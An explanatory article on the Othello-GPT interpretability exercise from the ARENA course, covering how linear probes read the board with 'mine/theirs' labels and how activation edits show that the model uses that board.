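# Probing Othello-GPT: a beginner's exercise in finding a world model inside a neural network

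## The game, the model and the exercise

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, that continues lists of moves in the board game Othello. It learned from the lists alone, without being given the board, the rules or any hint that the lists came from a game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to study whether such networks only pick up statistical regularities in their training sequences or form a world model, an internal representation of the process that generates the sequences. In Othello, that process is a game on a board of 64 squares, so the question is whether the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) encode the board.

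Li and colleagues found that the network's activations encode the board, and Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found a much simpler way to read it. ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, turned this work into an exercise. A learner reads the board from the trained network's activations, edits that encoded board, and checks whether the predicted moves change to match. The exercise belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network produces its outputs by studying its internals.

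Most work in that field can't be checked against known correct answers. If someone claims to have found where a language model represents a speaker's honesty, no program can supply the correct value for an arbitrary page of text. Othello has no dice or hidden cards, so the list of moves determines the board, and a short program can replay the moves to give the content of every square after each one. A learner can therefore check each reading from the network square by square. The same program lists the legal moves, so the learner can also use it to check the network's predictions. The program can't show whether the network uses the information the learner has found, so the exercise includes editing as well as reading.

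### One line on the board

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc. A move traps an unbroken line of opposing discs, along a row, column or diagonal, if the new disc is at one end and another disc of the player's colour is at the other. All discs trapped by the move, in every direction, change colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

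One diagonal illustrates the rule. In Nanda's notation, the letters A to H name the rows from top to bottom and the numbers 0 to 7 name the columns from left to right, so C0, D1 and E2 are consecutive squares on a diagonal running down and to the right from the left edge. Suppose C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc ("theirs") and E2 holds a disc of the player about to move ("mine"). C0 is then a legal move, and playing there flips D1.

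If D1 were empty or mine, there would be no opposing piece to trap on this line. If E2 were empty, no piece of mine would close off the run. If E2 were also theirs, the capture would depend on F3, the next square along. Even without a capture on this line, C0 might be legal because of another. The example comes from Othello-GPT itself, where Nanda found a single unit that responds to roughly this pattern (C0 blank, D1 theirs, E2 mine).

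The words "mine" and "theirs" let one description of the pattern cover both players. Colour labels would require two versions, white on D1 and black on E2 when black is to move, and the reverse when white is. The choice of labels also matters a great deal for reading the network.

Discs never leave the board, so a filled square stays filled, but a disc can change colour many times in one game, and the move that flips it may be several squares away. For this reason, Nanda judged the state of an Othello board much harder to compute from a move list than that of a chess board.

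### What happens inside the network

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. In Othello-GPT, each token stands for one of the 60 playable squares, since the four centre squares are already occupied when the game starts. The tokens don't include colour or coordinates. For example, C0 and D1 touch at a corner on the board, but the network has no information about this at the start of training, so it has to learn any geometry it encodes from the games.

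Each token first becomes a vector of 512 numbers. This vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each move position to which every later part of the network adds its output. Eight layers follow. In each layer, eight attention heads come first. A head collects information from the current position and earlier ones, never later ones, and adds its result to the stream. Then comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which handles each position separately. Its 2,048 neurons each take a weighted sum of the stream, pass it through a nonlinear function, and add a fixed vector back in proportion to the result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, set a layer out as two steps of addition. Write $r$ for the stream at one position on entering the layer, $a_1$ to $a_8$ for what the eight heads add there, and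 $m$ for the function that the MLP computes. Then the stream after the heads, $r'$, and the stream on leaving the layer, $r''$, are:

$$r' = r + a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_8$$

$$r'' = r' + m(r')$$

After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next move. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the two formulas build the stream by addition, a learner can later take any weighted sum of its numbers and split the result into the contributions of individual heads and neurons.

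The exercise uses two tools throughout. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property, such as the content of C0, from the activations. An intervention changes activations partway through a run to see how the output changes.

It isn't obvious that a network with Othello-GPT's architecture could track a board. A programmer would update the board after each move, but Othello-GPT processes all the moves in parallel and has only eight layers for a game of up to 60 moves. Any board it encodes at move 40 therefore can't come from replaying the previous 39 moves one by one. Nanda and colleagues point out that such a replay would need as many layers as the game has moves.

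### Legal moves, and a test for memorisation

Li and colleagues generated 20 million games for training and another 3,796,010 for validation, all made up of random legal moves. The network was trained only to predict the next move at each point in a game. Several moves are usually legal and all are equally likely, so the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves and gives almost none to the rest. The trained network comes close to this. In the games that Nanda examined, legal moves had log probabilities of around −2, or about one chance in seven, and illegal moves around −11, or less than two in 100,000.

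Li and colleagues measured accuracy by checking whether the network's top-scored move was legal at each step of games it had not trained on. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time, or about once in 170 full games, compared with 93.29% before training. This measure is lenient because it ignores everything below the top-scored move, so a network that could find only one legal move per position would pass. The evenly spread probabilities are better evidence that the network picks out the legal moves as a group.

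A second version of the network learned from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games between human players, with the rest held back for validation. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time. Nanda worked with the random-game version, which is the one "Othello-GPT" normally refers to. The result also doesn't depend on the exact size of the network or the board. *othello gpt 0* (2025), a replication on a six-by-six board with about 6 million parameters, reports legal predictions 99.97% of the time.

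Li and colleagues tested whether the network had simply memorised its games by removing part of the game tree from the training data. They trained a network on a new set of 20 million games, leaving out every game that began with C5 (C4 in Nanda's notation), one of Black's four possible opening moves. When they tested it on sequences it had never seen, its error rate was 0.02%.

Some positions in the removed quarter also occur in the games that remained because, as they note, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. But the network receives only moves, never boards, and the move lists were new, so a lookup table of past games would fail this test. A good enough set of rules of thumb, such as which squares tend to become legal after which moves, might pass it. Counting legal predictions can't rule that out, which is why people want to look inside the network.

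### ARENA's version

The course's full name is Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Its founder, Callum McDougall, now works on interpretability at DeepMind. The core of the course is a bootcamp, which O'Rourke and McDougall describe as a way to teach machine learning engineering for alignment. Kaieda (2026), a learner, reports in an unofficial log, *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, that the bootcamp lasts four to five weeks and had run eight times by August 2026. All the teaching material is free online, as notebooks that run in a browser.

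Kaieda lists twelve sets of exercises in the chapter on transformers. "OthelloGPT", number 1.5.3, comes straight after sets on two other small networks whose tasks have exact answers. One classifies brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and the other does modular arithmetic.

Each step builds on the one before it. Training or checking a probe requires the true board. The probe then supplies the directions along which to edit the activations, and a successful edit gives some reason to trace how the network computes the board.

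Nanda made these discoveries in a different order. He first measured how much each layer's output raised or lowered the logits, but the project then stalled. He made progress again with activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run into another, nearly identical run to see what it affects. Patching led him to the neuron for the C0–D1–E2 line, which gave him the idea for the mine/theirs labels, and he trained a probe only after that. The main results took about 20 hours. A learner who starts from the probe avoids most of the confusion but also misses most of the guesswork that led to the result.

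### Setting up

The rest of the exercise depends on the program that computes the true board. For each move, it places a disc, searches outward in all eight directions, flips any discs the new one has trapped, and switches to the other player. A convenient encoding is 1 for black, 0 for empty and −1 for white. Multiplying the boards by −1 and 1 on alternate moves then converts the colours into "mine" and "theirs".

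The model uses the activation at each move's position to predict the reply, so "mine" refers to the player about to move. Black's opening move is at position 0, so white is to play there and black is to play at the odd positions. The signs are easy to reverse, and Nanda's first flipped board had them the other way round, with 1 for theirs.

The squares need converting as well, because the network's numbering skips the centre. Nanda wrote functions to convert between three systems: the network's move numbers from 1 to 60, positions from 0 to 63 on the full board, and printable labels from A0 to H7. Li and colleagues use a fourth system in the original paper, with columns numbered from 1. Counted row by row, the squares on the diagonal have the following numbers and labels, with the bottom right corner included for comparison.

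| Label, columns from 0 | Label, columns from 1 | Position on the full board | Network's move number |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | C1 | 16 | 17 |
| D1 | D2 | 25 | 26 |
| E2 | E3 | 34 | 33 |
| H7 | H8 | 63 | 60 |

The gap between the last two columns changes partway down the board, so a conversion checked only on the top rows can be wrong everywhere below them. Other code may use yet another numbering. *othello gpt 0* numbers A1 as 0 and B1 as 1, so its letters label columns.

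Nanda ran the network once on 100 games and saved the activations to avoid running it again for every new question. Some of the work on single neurons used only 50 games, or about 3,000 moves. At ordinary precision, the residual stream after one layer takes up only about 12 megabytes for 100 games. Nanda also loaded all 4.5 million available games into memory, but later thought 10,000 would have been more than enough.

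It helps to plot the board early, showing both the true state and the logits on their squares, because a list of 60 numbers is hard to interpret. But plotting can easily take too long. Nanda spent about four hours on graphics, part of it fixing bugs in an animated board with a slider, and thought much less would have been enough. Spending half an hour or so playing Othello against a computer was a better use of time.

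Nanda dropped every game that had fewer than 60 moves or contained a pass. The network's input vocabulary has 61 tokens, including token 0 for passing. Without passes, the players strictly alternate, so a move's place in the sequence is enough to tell whose turn it is.

Nanda trained the probe without the first five and last five positions of each game, because the residual stream is about 20 times as large on the first move as on any other, and the last few moves also looked odd. A full game gives 59 positions, since the network receives every move except the last, so this left 49 per game, or roughly 5,000 for the 100 stored games. Leaving out the ends also makes the probe's task somewhat easier than the one in the original paper, which Nanda believed had used whole games, so the two sets of accuracy figures aren't quite comparable.

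## Training a probe to read the board

Li and colleagues started with the simplest kind of probe, a linear one, and it did badly. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the residual stream to get three scores for each square, one each for black, white and empty, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With $x$ for the 512 numbers of the stream at one position and $W$ for the weights, the probe for one square is:

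$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

Its error rate never fell below 20.4% at any layer. They then added a hidden layer:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2x))$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine its inputs in ways that a weighted sum can't. The error fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer. Over 100 repeats with different random seeds, the standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points, so luck doesn't explain the gap. The researchers concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly.

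The linear probe's 20% error means it had picked up very little about colour. A probe that always answers "empty" gets 47% of squares wrong, so on average about 47% of squares hold a disc. Telling filled squares from empty ones is easy, because a square is filled if it appears in the list of moves. A probe that did this perfectly but guessed colours at random would be wrong on half of the filled squares, or 23.5% of all squares, which is only slightly worse than the linear probe.

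### Reading the board or computing it

The two-layer probe's success was harder to interpret, because a powerful enough probe can compute the board even if the network doesn't. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* gives the extreme case of a probe that extracts the list of moves from the activations and then computes the board from scratch. This probe would score very well, but would only show that the activations preserve the network's input.

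To check whether the probe was computing the board from the moves itself, Li and colleagues trained the same probes on a network with random, untrained weights. An untrained network still passes on some information about the moves, so a probe that could compute the board from the moves alone should do fairly well there too. The two-layer probe's error on the untrained network was 25.4% to 26.4%, only slightly lower than the linear probe's 26.7% to 28.9%. On the trained network, the probe's hidden layer cut the error by about 20 points at the best network layer.

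So the two-layer probe wasn't replaying whole games. But it might still have been doing the last step of the computation, using simpler features that the trained network held. Nanda suspected this because he expected networks to represent features as directions in the residual stream. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted the same in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper and thought the encoding was truly non-linear. Olah turned out to be right, and the probe's last step amounts to one multiplication per square.

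### Why colour is the wrong label

Nanda's "mine" and "theirs" labels solve the puzzle because they combine a disc's color with the color of the player about to move. If black is +1 and white is −1, the product of the two colors is +1 when the disc belongs to that player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

| Disc | Player to move | Product | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Black (+1) | +1 | mine |
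| Black (+1) | White (−1) | −1 | theirs |
| White (−1) | Black (+1) | −1 | theirs |
| White (−1) | White (−1) | +1 | mine |

Othello-GPT stores the product of a disc's colour and the player to move, with black as +1 and white as −1. The sign stored in the residual stream for a black disc therefore changes after every move, as long as nobody flips the disc and the players alternate. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine the stored sign with the sign of the player to move. The disc is black if the two signs agree and white if they differ. This is an exclusive or (XOR), a standard example of a function that a linear classifier can't compute.

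A linear probe computes a score $am + bt + k$, where $m$ is the stored sign and $t$ is the turn. The score should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For the two black rows, the scores are $a + b + k$ and $-a - b + k$. They add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be positive. For the two white rows, the scores are $-a + b + k$ and $a - b + k$, which also add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be negative. Since $k$ can't be both, no choice of weights gets all four rows right.

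A hidden layer solves the problem. The colour equals $\frac{1}{2}(|m+t| - |m-t|)$, and each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, since $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$, so four hidden units per square are enough. Nanda guessed that the two-layer probe had learned an XOR of this kind.

The guess requires the network to encode the turn as well. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a linear probe on a similar network to read the next player's colour, with over 99% accuracy. The probe's "black to play" and "white to play" directions were almost exact opposites, as expected if the turn is encoded as a single sign. A linear probe can read both inputs to the XOR but not the XOR itself.

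Nanda tested the idea without changing the labels. He trained one linear probe for black, white and empty only on odd positions, where black is to play, and another only on even positions, where white is to play. With the turn fixed, $t$ is a constant and the XOR disappears. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their "black minus white" directions were close to negatives of each other. The second result is stronger evidence, because the two probes should have found the same direction if the network stored colour. The odd-position probe also worked fairly well on even positions when Nanda flipped its output, without retraining, though it did less well on the corners.

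In hindsight, Nanda thought it would have been cleaner to train one probe on all positions with mine/theirs labels, and later projects did so.

### Accuracy by layer

Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer using the new labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, did the same with their own eight-layer network, which they had trained on random games. Here are the percentages of squares that these probes and the two colour probes from 2022 classified correctly, with layers counted from 1.

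| After layer | Colour, linear (2022) | Colour, two-layer (2022) | Mine/theirs, linear | Mine/theirs, linear, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

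With the right labels, the linear probe beats the two-layer colour probe at every layer of Othello-GPT. At its best, it gets about one square wrong in every four boards. Both 2023 papers also report that linear colour probes are about 75% accurate at nearly every layer, which means about 16 wrong squares per board.

The papers number layers differently. Li and colleagues count from 1, as do Hazineh and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues number their columns from 0 to 7, and in their notation 0 is the stream before any layer has run. The 90.9% in their column 0 almost certainly belongs to the output of the first layer, where it matches the replication. It can't come from the stream before that layer, which holds only the latest move and its place in the game. A probe there could tell empty squares from filled ones only 76.8% of the time. Nanda's code also counts from 0, so his "layer 6" is the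 seventh.

The baselines for untrained networks differ much more. Converted to accuracy, Li and colleagues' result for a linear probe on an untrained network is 71% to 73%, while Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37%. The lower range is close to random guessing among three labels and well below the 53% from always answering "empty", which even a poor probe should learn to do. The higher baseline therefore looks more trustworthy, and the two papers' gains over an untrained network can't be compared directly. Even measured from the higher baseline, the rise from about 72% to 99.6% is large.

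Nanda and colleagues also report a baseline that uses no network. It guesses the most common state of each square at each move number, based on 60,000 games, and reaches 61.8% accuracy.

### The training procedure

Othello-GPT's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. The learner runs the model on a batch of games, takes the residual stream after one layer, and pairs its value at each move with the true board after that move. The probe is an array of 512 × 64 × 3 weights, 98,304 in all. It turns each stream value into 192 scores, three per square, and applies softmax to each square's three scores. No two squares share weights, so the probe is equivalent to 64 small classifiers trained at the same time.

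The loss is cross-entropy, which penalises the probe for giving the correct label a low probability. If $y_s$ is the true content of square $s$ and $p_s$ is the probe's distribution for that square, then the loss at one position, averaged over the squares, is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{64}\sum_{s=1}^{64}\log p_s(y_s)$$

A probe that assigns equal probability to the three labels has a loss of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The training loss should start near this value if the initial weights are small, and then fall quickly.

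Nanda had never trained a probe before and guessed the settings. He used AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.0001, weight decay of 0.01, betas of 0.9 and 0.99, and a batch size of 100. Nanda and colleagues later used a learning rate 100 times higher with the same weight decay and betas. Both learning rates worked, so a beginner probably doesn't need to spend long on tuning.

The amount of data isn't critical either. Nanda trained on four million games and thought far fewer would do. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million available, but their probes converged after about 100,000 training samples. Baldwin used 10,000 games and got above 97% from the fifth layer on. The 100 games saved during setup are enough for checking a finished probe but probably too few for training one, since each square has 1,536 weights to fit and neighbouring positions in a game are very similar.

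Some games have to be kept out of the training data. Nanda and colleagues kept 512 for validation, stopped training once the validation loss no longer improved, and tested on another 1,000. Li and colleagues instead split individual pairs of activation and square at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation, so positions from the same game could appear in both sets. Splitting by whole games is the stricter test because consecutive boards share most of their discs.

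Nanda picked the seventh layer because it seemed safely late. It later turned out that the network had already finished computing the board by the fifth, and the same probe worked well there without retraining. Accuracy keeps rising slowly until the seventh layer, but by then the stream also contains a lot of information about the next move, which a probe can also pick up. The fifth layer is probably the better choice for a learner who wants to edit the board later.

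Nanda left out the first five and last five moves, but suggested checking whether this helps. A learner can train on the middle moves and then plot the accuracy for every move number. Accuracy will probably decline somewhat late in the game even with a good probe, as Nanda and colleagues found.

### From three vectors to two directions

The trained probe has three weight vectors for each square, $w_{\text{mine}}$, $w_{\text{theirs}}$ and $w_{\text{blank}}$. Only the differences between them matter, because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the softmax unchanged. Two directions per square therefore carry everything the probe has learned:

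$$d_{\text{mine}} = w_{\text{mine}} - w_{\text{theirs}}$$

$$d_{\text{blank}} = w_{\text{blank}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{\text{mine}} + w_{\text{theirs}})$$

The weighted sum $x \cdot d_{\text{mine}}$ is exactly the logarithm of the probe's odds that a disc is mine rather than theirs, so a positive value means mine. The value is meaningful only when the square is occupied, so the learner has to check for a blank first.

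The blank direction is less principled, as Nanda admitted. A zero on this direction doesn't mean that the probe is undecided. If the scores are 5 for mine, −1 for theirs and 2 for blank, the probe is 95% sure that the disc is mine, but the blank coordinate is 2 minus the average of 5 and −1, which is zero.

Nanda computed both directions from his odd-position probe, where black is "mine", and scaled them to length one. The four centre squares are never blank, so the whole board takes 64 + 60 = 124 directions, about a quarter of the 512 dimensions if none of them overlap.

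### Common errors

Most labelling mistakes have recognisable effects, and checking the labels after Black's opening move catches several of them. The board then holds four black discs and one white disc, with White to play, so four discs should be labelled "theirs" and one "mine".

- If the labels are still colours, accuracy sticks at around 75%, with nearly all the errors on filled squares.
- If "mine" and "theirs" are swapped everywhere, accuracy doesn't suffer at all, because the probe simply learns the opposite direction. The opening position gives it away by showing four "mine".
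- In games with a pass, labels that flip on every move are wrong from the pass onwards. Baldwin avoided this by working out who was actually to move at each position. Dropping those games, as Nanda did, also works.
- If each activation is paired with the board before the move instead of after it, the opening position shows two discs of each kind. This one is easy to miss in the overall accuracy, since a move changes only one new square and the discs it flips. The errors gather on exactly those squares.
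- Corners are empty for most of the game, so a probe can score well on them by nearly always answering "empty". Accuracy should be computed separately for corners that hold a disc. Nanda worried about this imbalance beforehand, but ordinary training coped with it.
- Without an untrained network for comparison, an accuracy of 72% can look like a discovery.

Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a set of course notes on probing, adds a test for overfitting, which is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If the probe still scores well on its training data, it is memorising examples.

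None of these checks can show that a probe has found the same direction the network uses. Training rewards a probe for using anything that correlates with the right answer, and the states of different squares on an Othello board are often correlated. For instance, a corner can be filled only after one of its neighbours has been. Baldwin found that the directions for the corner A1 and its diagonal neighbour B2 overlapped, but couldn't tell whether the network mixes the two squares or the probe was using one as a hint about the other.

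Nanda ran into a similar problem with the blank directions. He had plotted how much the most variable neurons in the fifth layer write to the stream along each blank direction, and each neuron seemed to mark only one square as blank. He nearly published this as a good result, but there was no obvious reason for neurons that late in the model to be doing it. A square is blank unless someone has played there, which a single attention layer can probably work out.

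This was because the blank directions partly coincided with the unembedding, the final map from the stream to the logits. Only a blank square can be a legal move, so a high logit for a square is strong evidence that the square is blank. Nanda had trained the probe after the seventh layer, where the model has already partly computed the logits, and the probe had apparently learned to use them. The neurons had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 0.9 with the unembedding (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), higher than with the blank directions, so they were probably raising the logits of particular moves.

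Nanda also considered that the overlap might be a property of the network itself, which could be using the blank directions to help produce the logits. Either way, a learner should compare each blank direction with the unembedding for the same square before using that direction to interpret any neuron.

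## Testing whether the model uses the board, and tracing how it computes it

An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about the board, but the model may not use that information. It could be left over from an earlier step or be a by-product of some other computation. Hazineh and colleagues found a case like this in a one-layer version of the model. It predicts legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe reads the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the full-size model. But when they edited the board encoded in its activations, the predicted moves didn't change to match. This isn't very surprising, since only the unembedding comes after that layer, and one linear map can do little to turn a board into a list of legal moves. Edits also had no effect in the last two layers of their eight-layer model, where the probe is close to its most accurate.

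### Three ways to edit the board

Li and colleagues edited the activations by gradient descent, using their two-layer colour probe. If $B'$ is the board they wanted, $L$ the cross-entropy loss and $\alpha$ the step size, each step is:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

This is like training the probe, except that the probe's weights stay fixed and the activations change. They edited only the activations at the position of the latest move, first after the fourth layer and then after each later layer. Later layers can easily undo a single edit, because they still use activations from before the edit. In one of their examples, the next layer switched the disc back, and the change lasted only after they had repeated the edit in later layers.

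In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda was wary of this method because gradient descent can push activations far from anything the model normally produces, but he still found the result very convincing. The optimisation targets only the probe's output, and the probe contains no information about which moves are legal, so the model itself must convert the new board into moves.

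A linear probe makes the edit much simpler. Let $u$ be the mine-minus-theirs direction for one square, scaled to length one. Nanda took the stream's coordinate along $u$, reversed its sign and multiplied it by a scale $s$:

$$x' = x - (1+s)(x \cdot u)\,u$$

The new coordinate is $-s$ times the old one. With $s = 1$, the edit only reverses the coordinate's sign and leaves everything perpendicular to $u$ unchanged.

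Nanda and colleagues later used an even simpler formula, which ignores the current coordinate and adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector $w$ for the desired content (mine, theirs or blank):

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

They did this at every layer. Adding the blank vector erases a disc, which Li and colleagues hadn't tried.

### Turning D1 from theirs to mine

On a diagonal where C0 is blank, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, C0 is a legal move. If D1 becomes mine, C0 should stop being legal unless another line also allows it.

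The real stream has 512 numbers, but three invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $x = (-3, -1.5, 2)$. The coordinate is $-1.8 - 1.2 = -3$, which the probe reads as theirs. With $s = 1$, the edit gives:

$$x' = x + 6u = (0.6,\ 3.3,\ 2)$$

The new coordinate is $0.36 + 2.64 = 3$, so the probe now classifies the square as mine by the same margin as it previously classified it as theirs. Adding $2u$ would have left the coordinate at −1, still theirs. If the coordinate had started at −0.5, reversing it would give only a weak "mine", while adding $6u$ would give a strong one. For this reason, Nanda suspected that a fixed size would work better than his scaling.

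To score the edit, the learner also changes D1 on the true board and recomputes the legal moves. Suppose six moves were legal before and the edit makes only C0 illegal. (In a real game, the new disc on D1 might also make other moves legal.) The edited board has $N = 5$ legal moves, so the learner takes the model's five top-scored moves and counts false positives and false negatives. If C0 is still among the five, it is a false positive and the legal move it displaced is a false negative, for two errors. The learner always compares equal numbers of legal and top-scored moves, so each false positive comes with a false negative.

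The baseline is the same score for the unedited model. That model spreads its probability about evenly over the six original moves, so its top five will probably include C0, which counts as two errors. But which of the six moves ranks last is a matter of chance, so one board isn't enough to judge a method.

### Results over 1,000 boards

The table gives average errors per board. Each row covers 1,000 test cases, and each case changes one square.

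| Edit | No intervention | Gradient descent, non-linear probe | Adding a linear probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Flipping, boards reachable by legal play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Flipping, boards unreachable by legal play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 | not tested |

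Since a failed edit produces at least two errors, an average of 0.10 means that at most 5% of the boards had any errors. For erasing with the linear probe, the figure is at most 1%.

The results on the unreachable boards are the hardest to explain without a world model. No legal game leads to these boards, so the model can't have learned which moves usually follow them, but it still predicts the moves that would be legal on them.

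Edits that shouldn't change whether a move is legal are also worth trying. Suppose D1 and E2 are both theirs and F3 is mine, so playing C0 traps two discs. Turning E2 into mine should leave C0 legal, because D1 is still trapped between C0 and E2. Li and colleagues saw this pattern when they edited squares one at a time and recorded how much each edit lowered the probability of a chosen move. When a move captured several discs in a line, only the first mattered. A method that only damaged the activations would be unlikely to follow the rules this closely.

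Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) later repeated the linear edit in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* and got close to zero errors on 1,000 samples, even when they changed several squares at once. However, they tried every combination of scales from 0.25 to 2.5 for each sample, so their result shows that a good scale usually exists but is weaker evidence of how well a single fixed scale would work.

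### Choosing the layer and the scale

Nanda's first attempt worked with a single edit after the fifth layer, using $s = 1$. Later attempts needed more adjustment. He tried scales from 0 to 16, and he fixed one failed edit by moving it a layer earlier. Flipping two discs together had a weaker and more fragile effect. He ran only a handful of case studies, with no benchmark, and considered them the weakest part of his investigation.

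The studies disagree on whether editing one layer is enough to change the model's predictions. Baldwin flipped two discs with a single edit after the fourth layer and got nearly perfect predictions. But on their benchmark, Nanda and colleagues had to edit more than one layer before the predictions changed. They suggest that the model may still use information written by earlier layers, or that later layers may undo the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly argues that one layer may be enough to read a world model but not to control it if several layers build and use it. The successful single-layer edits were mostly examples with hand-tuned scales, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

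Editing works best at the middle layers in all of these studies. Edits that start too early act on a board the model hasn't finished computing, and edits that come too late leave it too few layers to work out the new moves. The best layer for editing can also differ from the layer where a probe reads the board most accurately. Baldwin tested this by overwriting the entire stream with a stream computed from another game's board, about 28,000 times. Edits at the fourth and fifth layers gave the fewest errors, although his probe was most accurate after the sixth.

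Editing every layer may push the activations too far, as Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) warn in *MetaOthello*, where they used this method on models trained on variants of Othello. A learner could reasonably begin with one board and one edit after the fourth or fifth layer before running a benchmark that edits several layers.

The stage of the game may also affect how well edits work. Hazineh and colleagues, who edited one layer at a time, found that edits worked mostly early in the game. Nanda and colleagues edited all layers on 1,000 positions after move 30 and still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. So the model uses the board late in the game, even though it often finds late moves before it has computed the full board.

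### Partial effects and dropout

Even a successful edit may not make a newly legal move as likely as the other legal moves. In Nanda's games, an edit might raise the move's log probability from about −11 to −4, when ordinary legal moves are near −2. This multiplies its probability by about 1,100, to 1.8%, which is still about a seventh of the probability of an ordinary legal move.

The error count doesn't show this, because a move at 1.8% counts as a success as long as it ranks above every illegal one. It would also pass the test used by Lee and colleagues, who counted every move above 1% as predicted. The log probabilities are therefore worth plotting alongside the errors.

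Nanda gave several possible reasons for the shortfall. He had trained his probe on a later layer than the one he edited, and the model may compute a square's state across neighbouring layers. The model was also trained with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero. This favours storing the same information in more than one place, so changing one direction might leave another copy intact.

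Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such a copy. They trained a probe after the sixth layer, removed its two directions for each square from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they concluded that the representation is unique. Always answering "empty" should score higher than 33%, so the figure is oddly low unless they weighted the three labels equally. If the result holds, there is no second linear copy in that layer's stream, but the result can't rule out backups in other layers or later components that compensate for an edit.

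### An accurate probe that edits badly

Baldwin also tried editing properties other than the board, starting with whose turn it is. Reversing the turn after the first layer made later layers rebuild the board for the other player. In his example, the predicted moves were nearly right, but two illegal moves got as much probability as the legal ones. This supports the idea that the model uses the turn to work out which discs are "mine".

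For the second, he trained a new model on 5 million games between players with a preferred corner. Each player chose the legal move closest to that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A linear probe identified which of the four corners was preferred with 99% accuracy. When Baldwin edited along the probe's directions, he could only sometimes change the move the model rated most likely, and he never fully reversed the preference. Larger edits made all moves, legal or not, about equally likely.

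The edits also immediately disturbed the model's representation of the board, which later layers then restored. A player who prefers the top left corner ends up with many discs there, so the probe can get much of its accuracy from the discs alone. A probe on the model trained on ordinary random games, which involve no player preferences, still reached 93%. The 99% probe had probably found a mixture of player type and board, which was enough to read the player type but not to edit it.

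A milder version can happen with single squares. When Baldwin flipped A1, whose direction overlaps with B2's, B2 flipped as well, and the model gave too little probability to B4. That prediction fit the board the probe read after the edit, though not the board he had intended. A learner who gets strange predictions after an edit should therefore use the probe to read the whole board again, since another square may have changed.

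### Splitting a reading into its sources

Once edits have shown that a direction matters, the learner can ask which parts of the model write to it. Since the layers build the stream by addition, any linear reading of it splits the same way. If $e$ is the initial vector at a position, $a_{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ the output of that layer's MLP, the reading along a direction $u$ is:

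$$x \cdot u = e \cdot u + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h} \cdot u + \sum_l m_l \cdot u$$

The split is exact, but it only counts direct contributions. When a head supplies information to an MLP, the split attributes the MLP's resulting output entirely to the MLP.

Nanda tried this partway through one game. The MLPs contributed almost nothing along the mine/theirs directions for most squares, but they had a strong effect for a central stripe of discs that the opponent had just captured. He guessed that MLPs compute which discs a move captures and that attention collects the results over the game.

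Nanda and colleagues later found more evidence that the model tracks captures. They trained a linear probe to read which discs the latest move had flipped, then subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction for one of those discs from the model's activations. The model's average error, measured against the board without that flip, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This edit is weaker than changing the disc directly, but it shows that the model uses the information. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which fits the mine/theirs labels.

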